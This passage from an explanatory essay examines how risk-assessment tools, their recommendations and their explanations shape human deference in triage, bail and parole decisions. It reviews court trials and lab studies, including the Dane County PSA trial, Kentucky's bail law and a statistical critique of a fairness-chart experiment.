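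She might also use the information in a way the hospital did not intend. Suppose she learns that the software put a patient's risk at 12%, below the 15% cut-off. She could move him to level 2 because she sees that his lips are blue, information the software lacks, and she would then be correcting the prediction. But if she moved him because she thinks 15% is too high, she would be overruling the committee that chose the cut-off. If many nurses did that, the cut-off would in effect be lower and waits would be longer, which most of the committee voted against.

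The usual measures of reliance would count both decisions as overrides and treat the recommendation as right or wrong depending on whether the patient turned out to have an emergency. But a tool with a 15% cut-off can correctly assign level 3 to a patient with a 12% risk, even if he later gets worse. Researchers studying trade-offs would therefore need to ask clinicians why they departed from the advice. They could give every nurse the same cases and recommendations, tell half of them the cut-off and the number of errors of each kind, and count separately how often each group caught emergencies the tool had missed and how often it moved patients forward unnecessarily.

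## Do explanations change how far judges defer to a tool?

If a bail judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may hear about it, but normally nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. So judges have a reason to care about blame as well as accuracy when they decide whether to follow a tool.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision-support tools have so far had at most modest effects, on average, on pretrial and sentencing decisions, but the effect seems to depend on the judge and on whether the tool provides a score or a recommendation. Most of this evidence comes from real courts, whereas the experiments on explanations mostly involve lay people.

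### A randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it was the first such trial of a modern risk score with a real judge. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

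The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the trial. These percentages follow from their counts:

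| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the PSA's recommendations when the judge did not see them. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which suggests that the judge switched to the PSA's recommendation in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. That estimate assumes that seeing the PSA never led the judge to decide against a recommendation that their decision would otherwise have matched.

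The judge did not set cash bail noticeably more often after seeing the PSA, but the decisions about who had to pay it moved slightly closer to the tool's ranking.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Let G be the share of all defendants who would behave well if they got a signature bond. Staff allocated cases by number, so G should be about the same whether or not the judge saw the PSA. Then

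needless cash bail = G − successful signature bonds

error rate = failed signature bonds + G − successful signature bonds

Each term is a share of all cases. Nobody knows G, but it cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. From the counts that Imai and colleagues published, we calculate that the error rate for missed hearings was about 0.8 percentage points higher when the judge saw the PSA, and the rate for new arrests was about 1.7 points lower. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

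They calculated that following the PSA every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more needless cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A large language model also did worse than the judge. But these comparisons count both kinds of error equally. Imai and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is considered sufficiently worse than an unnecessary detention, so a county that put more weight on preventing crime might rate the tool more favourably.

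They also found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but found no substantial effect on racial differences. These findings are tentative. The trial involved a single judge, and the analysis treats cash bail as the harsh outcome even though some defendants could pay and go home.

### What a judge learns from half of the cases

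Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticise the Dane County trial for treating each case as independent. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may ignore it, or may apply patterns learned from the scored cases to the others. Either habit would make decisions with and without a score more alike, so the tool's effect would look smaller.

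In one of their models, a judge starts to follow the tool only after seeing its advice in more than a certain share of past cases, say 60%. A trial that provides advice in half of the cases would show no effect, because the judge would never start to follow it. If the court then adopted the tool for every case, the judge would follow it every time.

Other features of a trial could affect deference. In a second model, judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" results and respond less as the tool flags more people. In a third, they lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes. Limited capacity could matter in Dane County, where the tool recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it.

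Raji and Liu's models show how the trial could mislead, but they don't show that this judge behaved in any of these ways. A better trial would assign judges as well as cases, so that some judges saw the tool's advice in every case, some in half and some in none. That design would need many judges, and the Dane County trial had only one.

### New recommendations, same predictions

A tool can rate a defendant as a moderate risk, or recommend releasing him without requiring him to pay bail. Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which changes judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025) to distinguish their effects in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

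In spring 2011, a Kentucky pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and described the case. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether to require money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a later Kentucky defendant, Keith White, who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

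In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges require no money from anyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change the checklist and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase could have come from judges who had not previously asked for it.

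To isolate the recommendation's effect, she compared people just below and just above the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. They also had a better risk label and fewer earlier felony convictions, but they had those advantages before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

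This figure still needs a correction for the judges who had not heard the risk level before. Albright estimated that judges used it in about 80% of cases before the law, and that the label itself could account for at most 8.1 points. The smallest effect consistent with those estimates is

6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 30% to 40%. The 50% figure in McKay's article, for people near the cutoff, comes from an earlier version of the study.

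Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so a "low" label would have given judges almost no new information. The share of them who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study has less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimate for that period is imprecise. The law also changed which offences led to arrest, so Albright had to exclude the cases that this change might have affected. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both suggest that the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions.

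### Cover for a mistake

Albright's explanation is that if a judge released someone who then committed a crime, the judge could point out that state policy had recommended the release. As she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Her model gives a judge two costs to compare. Let p be the chance that a defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again if the judge requires no money, and let q be the chance that he stays in jail if the judge does require it. Let B be the cost to the judge of a visible mistake, and J the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when

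p × B > q × J

or, rearranged,

p > q × J / B

Suppose half of the people who get money bail cannot pay it (q = 0.5), and a visible mistake is five times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The judge will require money bail from anyone with a risk above 0.5 / 5, or 10%. If the tool's recommendation halves the blame for a mistake, that 5 falls to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released without paying, although the prediction and the harm he might do are the same.

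In effect, the recommendation changes the trade-off implicitly, so nobody has to persuade the judge that needless detention matters more than she thought. A man with 10 points who asked why he was "moderate risk" would have received the same explanation in May 2011 as in July, even though he had a better chance of avoiding money bail in July.

Albright calculates that to match judges' earlier practice, the state would have had to recommend release without payment only for people with fewer than 4 points. The legislature chose 14 instead, so the state recommended it for about 90% of defendants, when judges had been granting it to about 32%. Legislators presumably knew they were asking for more leniency, since they wanted to reduce the number of people in jail.

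Albright's evidence rules out a change in predictions more convincingly than it shows that judges wanted protection from blame. The results could also arise if some judges followed the recommendation because they thought an elected legislature had the right to set bail policy. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from it, as Dutch probation officers had to do with OxRec.

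Research on judicial elections gives some support to the idea that blame affects how far judges defer to a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so the extra deference does not seem to have made the decisions more accurate. Releasing someone whom a tool has recommended detaining would be especially hard to defend during a campaign.

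More lenient bail decisions don't necessarily mean fewer people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, possibly because some people who avoided money bail could have paid it.

A risk score can also shift the trade-off without any recommendation. Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in 2021 with 2,140 lay participants, some of whom decided whether to release defendants before trial. Seeing a risk assessment made these participants more sensitive to increases in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. They would not have been blamed for a mistake, so a desire to protect themselves from blame cannot explain the effect. Perhaps showing a number for risk draws attention to risk, when nothing on the screen measures how much a month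 in jail would harm the defendant.

The score in Green and Chen's study made people react more strongly to risk, while Kentucky's recommendation made judges more willing to accept risk. Both results suggest that a tool can influence how much a decision-maker cares about risk, as well as her prediction of it. Explaining the tool's prediction would not address that influence.

### Judges who override

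Courts keep a judge in charge partly so that someone can correct the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests how well judges do this, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest.

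Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. The recommendations still seem to have influenced judges, because the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

A judge may override the tool because they weigh the trade-off differently or because they make a different prediction about the defendant. To tell these apart, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18% of those released miss a hearing or are arrested again. If the tool had released the 80 with the lowest scores and that figure had been only 16%, the judge must have chosen less well whom to release, since both released the same number of people.

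The comparison requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges in this city worked shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. A lenient judge might well have released a defendant whom a strict judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes under more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below a given score.

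In one study of pretrial release, 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. On average, the overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or had a new arrest.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar defendants, so a court could not identify the better ones by measuring deference. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding on bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The worse judges were more likely to jail low-risk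 defendants after another defendant in one of their cases had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. But the Dane County comparison used the tool's own line between a signature bond and cash bail, which was stricter than the judge's, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing accuracy. The studies also involved different tools and very different numbers of judges.

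Angelova and colleagues' conclusion depends on what judges are supposed to do. The law in their city requires bail judges to release most people while minimising missed hearings and new arrests, so judges are not allowed to keep someone in jail as punishment. The aims of sentencing are less clear. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated the effect of judges fully following a tool's sentencing recommendations. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been an increase in the imprisonment of people under 23 relative to older defendants. Judges who departed from the tool's recommendations may have been making worse predictions, or may have thought that young people deserved another chance.

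Individual judges differ widely in how closely they follow recommendations. The American Constitution Society brief found "tremendous variation across judges" in Kentucky and Virginia. Angelova and colleagues cite research, including work by Shamena Anwar, Shawn Bushway and John Engberg of RAND, which finds that judges frequently override recommendations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that judges follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendants, and that a pretrial tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in release. A defendant's outcome may therefore depend on which judge reads his score, and an explanation of the score would not tell him how that judge tends to use it.

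### Explanations in the laboratory

None of these court studies compared judges who received an explanation with judges who did not. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, every judge had training in the scoring system and a report listing the facts behind each score. Most still did badly when they overrode the tool. They might have done worse without that information, but we can't tell, because they all had it.

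The experiments that varied the explanation used lay people. In 2021, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin asked online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with help from a model and one of several kinds of explanation. Feature attributions helped participants understand the model and trust it appropriately more than the other kinds did. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's accuracy. On a task about forests, where participants thought they knew less, many of the explanations achieved none of the researchers' aims. This suggests that people need some knowledge of the subject to use an explanation.

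The same year, Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested explanations that online participants could explore by changing the inputs. Two of their three tasks involved predicting crime. Participants found the model more useful with these explanations, but their predictions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. A court that asked judges whether they liked an explanation could easily conclude that it worked when it had barely improved their decisions.

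### A chart of the tool's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried something closer to explaining a trade-off. They showed participants a chart of the tool's supposed ethnic bias instead of explaining why it had given one person a certain score. A line marked the size and direction of the bias, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it.

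The 48 participants lived in the United States and were not legal experts. Half were Black and half were White. Each decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data for Broward County. The researchers had altered the profiles so that race and sex were no longer correlated with a worse record, and had added photographs of unrelated people.

Participants made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right and generated the charts with random numbers, rather than taking either from a real model. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that neither the recommendations nor the charts could improve anyone's predictions.

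Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average absolute gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and White candidates was 27.1 points without help, 18.8 with recommendations, and 14.4 with both recommendations and charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations significantly reduced ethnic bias compared with deciding alone.

The problem with that conclusion is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. An absolute gap is never negative, so averaging it across people does not cancel out chance differences. Those differences shrink only when each person makes more decisions.

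Imagine participants with no bias at all who flip a coin for every candidate. With n candidates of each race, the number of Black candidates denied minus the number of White candidates denied behaves like the number of heads in 2n flips minus n. The average absolute gap in denial rates is therefore

expected gap = C(2n, n) / 4^n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For four candidates of each race, it is 70 / 256, or 27.3%. The formula also gives the expected gap in false negative rates (paroling people who went on to reoffend), but there n counts only the reoffenders of each race. Daish and colleagues do not make this calculation. The table compares its results with theirs, in percentage points:

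| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in denials, participants | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in denials, coin flips | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Gap in false negative rates, participants | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Gap in false negative rates, coin flips | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |

Chance alone would produce almost exactly the pattern that the researchers attribute to fairer decisions. Real participants do not decide by coin flip, and someone who denied parole more or less than half the time would have a slightly smaller expected gap. But the averages provide no evidence that the charts reduced bias.

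Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers before the study. They ran a simulation with synthetic data and state that the variability introduced by the design was non-significant. This is hard to reconcile with the coin flips. For 48 unbiased people, the expected fall from 27.3 to 14.0 points is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it would usually be significant in a standard test.

The charts may still have had some effect. In the condition with charts, participants' gaps varied more than chance alone would produce (a standard deviation of 16.3 points instead of 10.8), so some people may have treated the two groups differently. The researchers could test whether the charts had an effect by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition.

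The study's other main result needs similar caution. On average, 45.3% of a participant's parole denials were correct when they decided alone, compared with 62.8% when they had charts. But half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials, pooled across participants, must have been correct even without help. The 45.3% average probably reflects the small numbers, since someone who makes eight decisions may deny parole only once or twice, or not at all.

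Seeing a chart did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the recommendations, which was 58.9% of the time without a chart and 56.6% with one. The advice was right half of the time, so someone who ignored it would agree with it about half of the time, however good their own judgment. The figures therefore suggest that, without a chart, participants adopted roughly 18% of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, compared with 13% when they had one.

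Many participants also had trouble reading the charts, even after watching a short video about them. On average, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system with charts as significantly harder to use than the other two.

A clearer chart could still leave out part of the trade-off. This one compared how often the tool's recommendations to deny parole were right for each group. Northpointe used that measure of fairness in the COMPAS dispute, so the chart could omit the unequal false positive rates that ProPublica objected to.

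### From lay participants to judges

Experiments with lay people can help find explanations that are hard to understand. If a chart confuses people who have just watched a video about it, a Kentucky judge with a few minutes on the phone is unlikely to get much from it. Judges may well be better at reading legal information, but legal training does not necessarily help them understand a false positive rate.

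The amount of deference measured in online experiments is much harder to apply to courts. A judge has decided many similar cases, hears from lawyers and may have a settled policy on which defendants to release. She may also have to give reasons for an override, answer to voters or read in the newspaper about someone she released. None of this applies to an online participant. If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, an experiment in which nobody can be blamed will miss one of the main causes of deference. It could also make an explanation look more effective than it would be in court, because a judge may recognise a bad recommendation and still think it safer to follow it.

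Researchers can get closer to real conditions by recruiting judges to decide invented cases. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan had 340 judges sentence an imaginary drug offender with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one, although both had the same assessed risk. The study didn't test explanations, but a similar one could do so by giving some judges a list of the tool's inputs and others its error rates and the reasons for its cut-off.

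An explanation of the cut-off might not make judges more independent. Suppose a Kentucky judge reads that the legislature knew some released defendants would be arrested again, and accepted this to keep thousands of others out of jail. She might disagree and override the recommendation more often. Or she might follow it more readily, because she could quote the legislature's reasons if someone she released was arrested again. Following it more readily would help defendants the tool recommends releasing, but a published reason for detaining people at a given level of risk could make it just as easy for her to justify sending a defendant to jail.
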